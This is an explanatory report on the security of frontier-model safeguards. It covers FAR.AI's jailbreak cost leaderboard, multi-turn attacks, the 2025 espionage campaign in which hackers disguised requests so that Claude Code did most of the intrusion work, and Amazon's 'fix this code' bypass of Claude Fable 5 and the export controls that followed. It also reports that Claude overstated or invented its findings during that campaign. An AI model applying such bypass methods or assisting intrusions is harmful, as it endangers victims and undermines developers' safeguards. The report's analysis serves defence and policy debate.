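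Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security because jailbreaks differ in severity. The test's design gives this some support. Timm and colleagues chose realistic harmful requests over worst-case ones, partly because safeguards may recognise the worst cases more easily. A model could do badly on this test and still block the most dangerous requests. But Google DeepMind has not published a comparable test showing that Gemini blocks them, and several hundred working attacks are hard to dismiss because of severity alone. Anthropic said the findings reflected its sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to a request for comment.

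The security company F5 ranks models separately, using its own attacks. In F5's *AI Insights August 2026*, Fable 5 ranked highest and Grok 4.5 lowest among that month's new models, which agrees with FAR.AI's results. Weak safeguards can improve in later models, however, and the newer Grok 4.7 is third in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. FAR.AI says it will update its leaderboard as models come out, and all four developers have released newer models since July.

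### What the dollar figures measure

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 figures by dividing what its random search spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. At $58 each, the 63 jailbreaks for Grok would total about $3,700. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a lower figure of $24 for cyber requests to Grok.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues estimated this attacker's bill separately, roughly as

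cost = price per test × tests per candidate × candidates tried.

The number of candidates tried depends on how common working jailbreaks are. The estimated effort also rises when the successful jailbreaks closely resemble each other, because ten versions of one idea give an attacker fewer independent chances than ten different ideas.

Most of the saving comes from discarding bad candidates early. The imagined attacker first tries each attack eight times and drops it if fewer than four tries succeed. The attacker then tests the remaining attacks 103 times each to be reasonably sure that they are universal. An attack that works on 80% of requests passes the first screen 99% of the time, while one that works on 20% passes about 6% of the time. Screening cuts the estimated cost of a chemical jailbreak for Grok from $719 to $102, and that of a cyber jailbreak for Gemini from about $6,200 to $581.

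The choice of method can change which domain looks weakest. By the simple average, cyber is Grok's cheapest domain to break, at $24. But when Timm and colleagues model an attacker who stops at the first success, cyber costs $206, the most of the four domains that broke. The ranking of the models is much more stable. When they varied the screen, the 75% threshold and several other settings, Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, and the other two cost far more.

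The researchers found no jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol whose cost they could calculate, so their figure for these models is a lower bound. If three in every 1,000 random combinations were universal, a search of 1,000 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. The researchers can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below 0.3%, and that an attacker searching the same way would have to try at least 333 combinations on average. They estimate that this search would cost $14,200.

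The $14,200 therefore reflects how long FAR.AI searched. Every domain where the random search found nothing gets the same figure, including biology on Grok and Gemini. The figure can't be used to tell whether Fable 5 is better guarded than GPT-5.6 Sol, and a longer search that also found nothing would have raised it for both. So the "over a hundredfold" gap between the models is a minimum, and it applies only to someone who draws combinations at random from FAR.AI's collection.

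These estimates cover only payments to the model's developer, and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They leave out wages, replacing banned accounts, and checking whether the answers are correct. Checking could add a lot to the total or almost nothing. Gleave points to one study in which jailbreaking cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, and to more recent research at Anthropic that found almost no loss in newer models.

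One advantage of measuring effort in dollars rather than expert hours is that anyone with the same software and attacks can repeat the measurement on another model and get a comparable number. AISI's hours depend on who did the work and what they already knew. To make its results comparable, however, FAR.AI had to fix the attacks in advance.

### Attackers who adapt

FAR.AI turned its test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which no known or easily discovered version of these attacks should reliably produce dangerous help. Timm and colleagues say that developers can meet it with defences that others have already described publicly and deployed. They say a model that fails has avoidable weaknesses, but one that passes may still be insecure.

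The main reason is that they left out attacks that change in response to the model. Such attacks can work especially well against the best-guarded models, but running them across so many requests would have cost far more. An attacker with one goal wouldn't need to run them across that many requests.

An attacker may learn something from a refusal about what to change, but FAR.AI's fixed attacks did not use that information. Such feedback can make a search much shorter. A lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, and a thief who tries them in random order needs about 500 attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief needs at most 30. A test that counted only random attempts would give both locks the same score.

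Attackers can succeed much more often when they adapt to a model's replies. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports on Cisco's test of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The test compared single requests with conversations in which the attacker could respond to the model. In conversations, the attack success rate rose from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro. It rose from low single digits to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4 and to between 11% and 16% for Anthropic's Claude models.

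Claude models were the best at refusing single requests, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate in conversations, about 8%, despite a relatively high rate on single requests. So a developer can't predict how a model will do against a persistent attacker just by scaling its single-request score. Settings also matter, since switching on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its rate in conversations by more than 40 percentage points, from 88%.

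Some evidence also covers the developers whose models held in July. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes four covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all refused the testers at first but later gave them information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. Four tests are too few to rank the models, but they show that a first refusal may not last. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan's public tracker of AI hazards similarly showed safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakening under sustained pressure.

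Gleave says FAR.AI's experts can still find universal jailbreaks in frontier models like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but it takes them on the order of weeks. That is much longer than the seven hours AISI reported in 2025, which is consistent with the best safeguards having kept improving, though the two teams may not have been looking for quite the same thing. Gleave's estimate is also a more useful description of Fable 5's resistance than the $14,200 figure, because the experts were free to adapt.

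Gleave has researched the subject for a decade and doubted for much of that time that anyone would solve it, but he now thinks defenders can have the advantage when the attacker needs long, detailed help. The attacker then has to keep the model cooperating for thousands of words without any monitor noticing. The argument is weaker when the attacker needs a single short answer, and Gleave suspects that researchers pay too little attention to narrow jailbreaks. FAR.AI's counts exclude these, because an attack that reliably unlocked two of the first eight requests in a domain would have dropped out at the first stage.

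### The weakest-model argument

FAR.AI subtitled its announcement "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", reasoning that an attacker who is refused by one company's model will try another's. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found evidence that members of the terrorist group Boko Haram had used six AI models or assistants, including Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, to plan violence.

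But switching to another model helps only if that model can do the task, so the cheapest approach is to bypass the least protected model that can. The table applies FAR.AI's average costs to three invented tasks, assuming the attacker has no other source of help.

| Invented task | Models that can do it | Lowest cost of a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| A | all four | $58, through Grok 4.5 |
| B | all except Grok 4.5 | $278, through Gemini 3.1 Pro |
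| C | only Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's claim is right about task A but wrong about task C. Improving Fable 5's safeguards would not make A harder, while fixing Grok's would raise its cost from $58 to $278. Grok's weakness doesn't affect task C, whose difficulty depends entirely on Fable 5. AISI likewise argues that strong defences on the most capable models can preserve the adaptation buffer that Toner describes.

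Real projects have several steps, and one difficult step can determine whether the project succeeds. If a project has nine steps like A and one like C, the attacker can get help with the nine from Grok but still has to get past Fable 5's guardrail for the tenth, or do that step without AI. The guardrail then protects against the whole project, as long as the attacker needs that step. But a narrow jailbreak would be enough to defeat it, and FAR.AI's result does not rule one out.

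The leaderboard measures safeguards, not what the models can do once someone has bypassed them, so it cannot show how many real tasks resemble A and how many resemble C. The way it was built suggests that most of its 360 requests are like A. Timm and colleagues made the checklist for grading each answer by extracting the important details from the answers of a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, so a model gets full marks for supplying details that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already supplied.

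The researchers did not test whether those details are accurate. If they are, the model with the weakest safeguards against these requests is one that anyone can download. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a frontier open-weight release. The first version of the leaderboard leaves such models out while FAR.AI works out a fair standard for them. By FAR.AI's own reasoning, fixing the safeguards on Grok and Gemini would make answers to these requests only slightly harder to get, though it would still matter for anything those models can do that open-weight models cannot.

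The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a rating system for cyber jailbreaks that takes this difference into account. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four measures: capability gain, the range of tasks it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Capability gain counts most. A $58 jailbreak of Grok would score zero on that measure if it only produced help that existing tools already provide, while a jailbreak of Fable 5 that took weeks to find could score three.

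## A real attack through a guarded model: the 2025 Claude Code espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group of hackers had got past Claude's safeguards and was using the model to break into companies and government agencies.

The hackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 and made the case public on 13 November.

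GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into "a handful" of them. The group got past Claude's refusal training by disguising the purpose of its requests.

### How much of the work Claude did

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the "tactical" work. People picked the targets. Claude looked for weaknesses in the targets' networks, wrote and ran code to exploit them, and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. It stopped at a few points for a person to approve the next step, such as breaking in or choosing which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes.

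The estimate leaves out the software that people in the group built beforehand to divide an attack into tasks, hand them to Claude and track the results. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, calls building this software the hardest part of the system.

The omission matters less the more often the group could reuse the framework. Suppose the framework took 400 hours of human work to build, and each target then took nine hours of Claude's time and one hour of a person's. Claude would have done about 2% of all the work with one target, 39% with 30 and 79% with 300, although its share of the attack alone would be 90% in every case. Klein thinks the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude, which is a more useful measure of what the hackers gained.

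The framework also seems to be what set this group apart. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used only 30 of the hacking techniques in a standard catalogue, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. Other hackers no longer have to build such a framework, because free, public ones now do much of the same job, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The report also says that every class of attacker the company investigates has adopted this way of working. One person working alone ran a campaign against European political parties. If a free framework cut the 400 hours to 40, Claude's share with 30 targets would rise from 39% to 79%.

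Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. These errors weren't a safeguard, since ordinary users get them too, and making the model more accurate for those users also makes it more accurate for attackers.

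### Doubts about the report

Many security researchers wanted more evidence. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which reports on a break-in usually include. These are traces, such as network addresses, that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said that the techniques were standard ones that defenders could already detect. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but said that outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to step in. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that several independent experts also had doubts.

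Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and other organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it. That helps those defenders but doesn't let anyone else check the report. Anthropic is still the only source for the number of targets, the number of break-ins and the 80% to 90% figure. One security consultant quoted by The Stack rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Anthropic's interests are mixed, because the case advertised what its model can do but also showed its safeguards failing.

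Anthropic has not published some of the evidence behind its attribution to China. Klein mentioned overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state hackers, targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security, and a working day from nine to six with weekends off. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that such a group would choose a closely watched American service when it could have used a private model, and suggested that the hackers wanted to be noticed. They may instead have wanted a better model, since other Chinese groups have also chosen American services.

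Outside investigators have since found some of those groups. The security company TrendAI caught suspected Chinese hackers using Claude Code inside a victim's network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations*. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found another group doing the same at a Taiwanese technology company. Neither case confirms Anthropic's figures for 2025, but both firms made their findings independently of Anthropic, which makes it much harder to dismiss reports of such attacks as marketing.

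### What failed and what worked

Claude's refusals failed to stop the attack, but Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected it. The company says the sustained activity triggered detection. This fits the earlier point that divided requests can look innocent one at a time but suspicious together.

| Safeguard | In the 2025 campaign | If the group had downloaded a model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | failed | the group could have removed it |
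| Monitoring | detected the attack after it had begun | no developer could see the activity |
| Account bans | cut off the accounts Anthropic found | no account to ban |
| Warnings to victims | Anthropic notified affected organisations | only if someone else noticed the attack |
| Improved classifiers | Anthropic updated them afterwards | the group could ignore any update |

The monitoring limited the damage but did not prevent it. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long the hackers had been active. By the time the company banned their accounts, they had stolen data and had apparently handed over their access to some networks to other teams. Banning a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network, so at that stage the warnings may have mattered more than the bans.

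Attackers have also found ways to get around account bans. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one group linked to China that pooled accounts from several AI companies, and another that tried to use software that registers accounts automatically. Others steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model and determine who is charged for it, so the activity appears to come from the key's owner. The lone attacker who targeted European parties used stolen keys for a month and got into at least 14 of 42 organisations before Anthropic stopped the campaign.

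Some attacks also move too fast for an investigation to stop. In another case in Anthropic's 2026 report, criminals went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A ten-day investigation can cut short a month-long campaign, but stopping a three-hour break-in takes a safeguard that acts immediately, such as the classifiers on Fable 5.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos models in the cases it covered from December 2025 to August 2026, all of which involved its weaker models. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the newer safeguards work, because Fable was on sale for less than three of those nine months, few people had access to Mythos, and Anthropic could have missed attacks.

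### Bypassed, downloaded or both

Attackers use both closed and open-weight models, and a single attacker often uses several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described this as a growing pattern. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both caught the same attacker on their services, and that the users of a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine phishing software they wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model.

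The best evidence of a preference concerns Chinese state-linked hackers. In NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, TeamT5's chief analyst Charles Li calls DeepSeek their "AI of choice" because it is fairly powerful and has very weak guardrails against hacking. They also want Western models, but the guardrails on those take much more effort to bypass. TeamT5 bases this on scripts and logs obtained from the hackers, though it could not always identify the model they used. It says these groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work.

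So guardrails do seem to push some attackers towards weaker models. Cost matters too. TeamT5 had recorded no attacks using Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model, and thinks it is too expensive for hackers to run.

In a case from May 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek to choose targets and start attacks without supervision. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the hacker had also set up four other Chinese models and briefly tried Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The attacks DeepSeek attempted by itself failed. Working by hand, the hacker stole data through one flaw but never took full control of a target. This was much less than GTG-1002 achieved, though a lone hacker and a well-funded state group differ in more than their choice of model.

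A model's refusal may not stop an operation, even if the user never gets around it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The user's other reports described a wider programme that ran the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines. ChatGPT was probably easier to replace here than it would be in a hacking operation, because propaganda requires less capable models.

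Some attackers still work hard to reach the strongest closed models. In the spring or summer of 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, all without success.

### What the reports miss

These reports don't show which kind of model attackers use more. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts, all of them on Claude because Anthropic sees only what happens there, and chose ones that Anthropic had enough detail about. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic covers the most notable cases and says they are not typical.

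When an attacker runs a downloaded model, investigators usually have to work from what the attacker leaves behind, which may not identify the model. Researchers who studied an AI-run operation against organisations in Taiwan never identified the model behind it. Google's analysts have high confidence that an AI model helped find a previously unknown software flaw, which criminals planned to exploit on a large scale, and write the attack code. They don't think the model was Gemini, but they don't name another. Unit 42 could read the instructions that the hacker it studied gave to DeepSeek only because, as IT Brew reports, the AI agent had accidentally put the hacker's files on a public server.

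This difference in visibility could badly skew the public record of attacks. Suppose 100 attackers use closed models and 100 use downloaded ones. If AI companies catch half of the first group and investigators identify the model in only 5% of cases in the second, the record will show 50 attacks through closed models and five through downloaded ones.

The names attackers use can also be misleading. Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as an independent model, ran on jailbroken commercial ones. Anthropic found a fraudulent reseller that claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but sent customers' requests to a different model. An attack that uses DeepSeek may not involve a downloaded copy, because DeepSeek also runs its models as an online service, where it could monitor and ban users.

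## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past the guardrails of Claude Fable 5. No misuse of the model had been reported, but the US government reacted much more strongly than it had to the hacks of 2025, which Anthropic's monitoring caught only after the hackers had broken into their targets. Export controls led Anthropic to switch Fable 5 off for everyone three days after it went on sale.

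### The launch and the safety margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share one underlying model, so only safeguards keep Fable 5's users from the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The company released Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software, as an upgrade to the restricted Mythos Preview.

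Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that Glasswing had just grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks thought 200 was still too few to make much difference. He made the main security argument for selling a guarded version widely, which is that defenders would match the speed of attackers only when everyone could use such a model on their own code.

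In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on cyber safeguards. Its own testers and outside bounty hunters spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. The model's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic said the classifiers switched users to the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. At 5%, a user with 20 sessions a week would be switched about once a week if the switches were spread evenly, but people who work on security or biology would presumably be switched far more often.

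Anthropic explains what its cyber classifiers block by sorting requests into three groups, a simpler division than its four classes of request. Ordinary debugging is benign, a request to find vulnerabilities is ambiguous, and a request to build a chain of exploits is harmful. The classifiers aim to block ambiguous and harmful requests. The safety margin consists of the benign requests closest to the ambiguous ones, and Anthropic made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

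A hypothetical example shows why the margin also helps against jailbreaks. A classifier scores each request's danger from 0 to 100, with benign requests below 30, ambiguous ones from 30 to 70 and harmful ones above 70. If it blocks everything from 30 up, a jailbreak that lowers any request's score by 10 points lets through ambiguous requests with true scores of up to 40. If the developer lowers the cut-off to 15, the same jailbreak unblocks only requests between 15 and 25, all of them benign. To get through a request with a true score of 80, an attacker would then have to lower its score by more than 65 points, rather than 50. However, the lower cut-off also blocks honest users' benign requests that score between 15 and 30.

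Real jailbreaks disguise some requests better than others. A change of wording can move one particular request most of the way toward the safe end of the scale, so even a wide margin fails to catch it. Amazon's researchers found such a change.

### What Amazon found and what the government did

Anthropic privately asked Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, to assess Amazon's paper. In her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security issues but produced patches when they asked it to fix the code. The researchers then turned the output into scripts that tested the patches, working by hand and in several steps.

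A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) points out that an attacker could therefore use a request to fix code to look for weaknesses. The test scripts could also help an attacker, because a good test of a patch often tries to trigger the flaw. Anthropic reported on 30 June that in one case Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. In its first statement, on 12 June, the company had mentioned only that the model identified flaws.

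Kahn reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding in a call with the White House. It is unclear why Amazon tested Fable 5's safeguards or when it first told Anthropic.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. It barred foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. US export rules can treat giving a technology to a non-citizen as an export even when that person is in the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

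### Whether the bypass justified the controls

Anthropic says that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The government's case therefore has to be partly inferred, but there was a serious case to make. Anthropic had warned at launch that Fable 5 could cause serious damage without safeguards. Within three days of launch, the government knew of a simple rewording that got past one of those safeguards. The model had also written exploit code at least once, and Anthropic says Fable 5 should block exploit development.

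Officials also had reason to worry about the underlying model, Mythos. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* quotes a claim that the National Security Agency used Mythos to break into classified systems within hours. If officials could not tell in a few days how much the rewording unlocked, they could at least reverse a suspension later.

Anthropic replied that the rewording had unlocked very little. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. Kimi K2.7 matters most because it is an open-weight model, so anyone could download it and find these flaws without bypassing Fable 5.

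The company also objected that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, releases of new frontier models would essentially stop. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process set out in statute, with clear and technically grounded rules.

Moussouris went further and denied that the finding was a guardrail bypass at all. Defenders routinely find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and she considers help with that cycle the most valuable thing an AI model can do for them. In her view, no developer could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. She had seen a similar problem in 2013, when an international export agreement added controls on "intrusion software" so broad that they also covered work on reporting and fixing flaws. She served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions.

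About 100 security professionals signed an open letter, organised by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports the related argument that the ban disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its GLM-5.2 model. The letter is useful evidence about what other models could do, but much weaker evidence about the bypass, since Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper.

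The design of Amazon's test limits Anthropic's comparison. The code contained flaws that people had already found or had planted. An ordinary model can probably find many of these too, so the test can show little of what a stronger model adds.

Suppose a program contains 20 flaws. Any current model can find 15 of them, and only the model underneath Fable 5 can find the other five. A researcher who tries a jailbreak on ten of the easy flaws will conclude that it adds nothing, but an attacker who uses it on the whole program may find the five that no other tool would have revealed. Anthropic showed that Amazon's examples were like the ten easy flaws. In its public account, Anthropic does not mention trying the technique on harder flaws, which would settle how much it could have unlocked.

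According to Anthropic, Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to let the model find flaws that other widely available models can find, and stop it from finding any others. But a programmer who submits a file and asks for a fix doesn't know in advance how obscure its flaws are, and the classifier doesn't have that information either.

This uncertainty is some reason for a short pause, but less reason for the one the government imposed. The directive restricted people by nationality, so an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality. It also covered Mythos 5, whose users were approved defenders already working with fewer safeguards. Amazon's finding does not explain why they should lose access.

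Politics may have played a part. Kahn cites an Axios report in which one unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's choice of Moussouris may have inflamed tensions and helped bring on the controls, because the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". This account has no bearing on whether her technical reading is right.

### The return and its cost

According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), the government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 on 26 June to a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

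Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only the technique as Amazon described it, so it does not measure how often someone who knows about the classifier and keeps changing the request would succeed.

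The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this when it announced the change but gave no number, so outsiders can't compare this drawback with the benefit.

Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, whose secretary had issued the controls. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had apparently prompted the controls.

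Anthropic blocked the reported technique, but the fix weakened the model for defenders, as Moussouris had predicted. She remained critical after the model returned, and titled her 2 July post on *Insights*, her company's blog, "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders". She argued that Chinese developers were advancing partly by distilling American models, and that cutting off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had inconvenienced them without slowing them down.

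Anthropic's comparison weakens both sides of this argument. If Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws as Fable 5, an attacker gains little by getting past the guardrail, and a defender whose request goes to Opus 4.8 loses little on those flaws. The guardrail has its largest effect, good and bad, on flaws that only Fable 5 can find. For easier flaws, it mainly hurts defenders by interrupting their work, and the interruptions can add up if a classifier stops them many times a day.

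### Other claims to have broken Fable 5

Like Amazon, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed a bypass that month, announcing a jailbreak of Fable 5 within days of the launch and publishing screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, treated the claim as a real bypass. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true one would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help.

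Screenshots alone can't settle the disagreement, because an answer about explosives may contain only information that Fable 5 is allowed to give, or may be too vague to use. Pliny also published the model's alleged system prompt, the hidden instructions that set its tone and behaviour. Anthropic does not consider revealing those instructions a security problem, and publishes such prompts itself.

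The bug-bounty company 0DIN measures this more systematically, by testing each new model against a collection of jailbreaks that have worked in the past. Of these, 130 still worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8, and 11 on Fable 5 before its withdrawal, an 88% fall from Opus 4.8. This is a large improvement against known techniques, but the count gives every jailbreak equal weight, so it does not measure how much help an attacker could get from the remaining 11.

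### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute was hard to resolve partly because the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic developed a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published it in July.

The scale combines four criteria. Capability gain measures how much a jailbreak helps beyond other available tools. Breadth measures how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. The other two criteria describe how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. Ease of weaponisation measures how much effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could learn of the technique, with full marks if it is already public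 and none if finding it takes months of specialist work.

The total score places a jailbreak at one of five levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one before. Anthropic's reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, or if a fix was unlikely soon.

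If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. The table applies the criteria to Amazon's finding. The ratings are the author's own and rely on Anthropic's comparison with other models.

| Criterion | Evidence | Author's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and reproduced the one exploit demonstration | Zero |
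| Breadth | The technique worked on several flaws, but mainly for the single task of finding them | Low to medium |
| Ease of weaponisation | The request was simple, but the researchers then had to do several steps by hand | Medium |
| Discoverability | The request was an ordinary one, and press reports have described it | High |
| Overall level | Zero capability gain ends the scoring | CJS-0 |

The result depends entirely on the first row. If the same request had led Fable 5 to find even a few serious flaws that other tools miss, the capability gain would no longer be zero, the high rating for discoverability would count, and the jailbreak could move up the scale. Assessors should therefore try the technique on harder material before rating the capability gain as zero.

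Testing for capability gain has clear advantages over asking only whether someone got past a guardrail. Developers can focus on the jailbreaks that give attackers something new, and a government has less reason to withdraw a model over help that people can get elsewhere. The scale also adjusts as other tools improve, as in Anthropic's Log4Shell example.

But someone has to judge what other tools can do, and a developer has an interest in rating them highly. Anthropic helped write a scale that would probably give a score of zero to the finding that led to its best product's withdrawal. Techzine agreed that the bypass was minor at most, but also saw Anthropic as trying to write rules for the whole industry. Amazon, whose researchers made the finding, also worked on the draft, which reduces this concern somewhat. Independent testers could reduce it further by running their own comparisons with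 other models.

The Frontier Model Forum's rating system, first released as version 1.0 in November, uses nearly the same four criteria. Tom's Hardware calls the system strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but has no confirmation that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, helped write it. The top score for capability gain, three, means that the jailbroken model can carry out cyberattacks about as well as it could with no safeguards. The developer still has to deal with a jailbreak that scores zero, but its ordinary policies should be enough.

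The framework is not yet an established standard. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test it against different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on the ratings in the meantime.

### Fable's safeguards since July

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a website where researchers report security flaws, to collect possible cyber jailbreaks. It also said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It does not appear to have published how many reports it has received or how serious they were. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether people are finding few jailbreaks or Anthropic is fixing many in private.

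No universal jailbreak of Fable 5 appears to have become public. Anthropic knew of none at the end of June, and FAR.AI's fixed attacks found none in July, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. These findings call for caution because FAR.AI's attacks also found nothing on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, yet AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* reports a universal jailbreak that got that model to help with cyberattacks.

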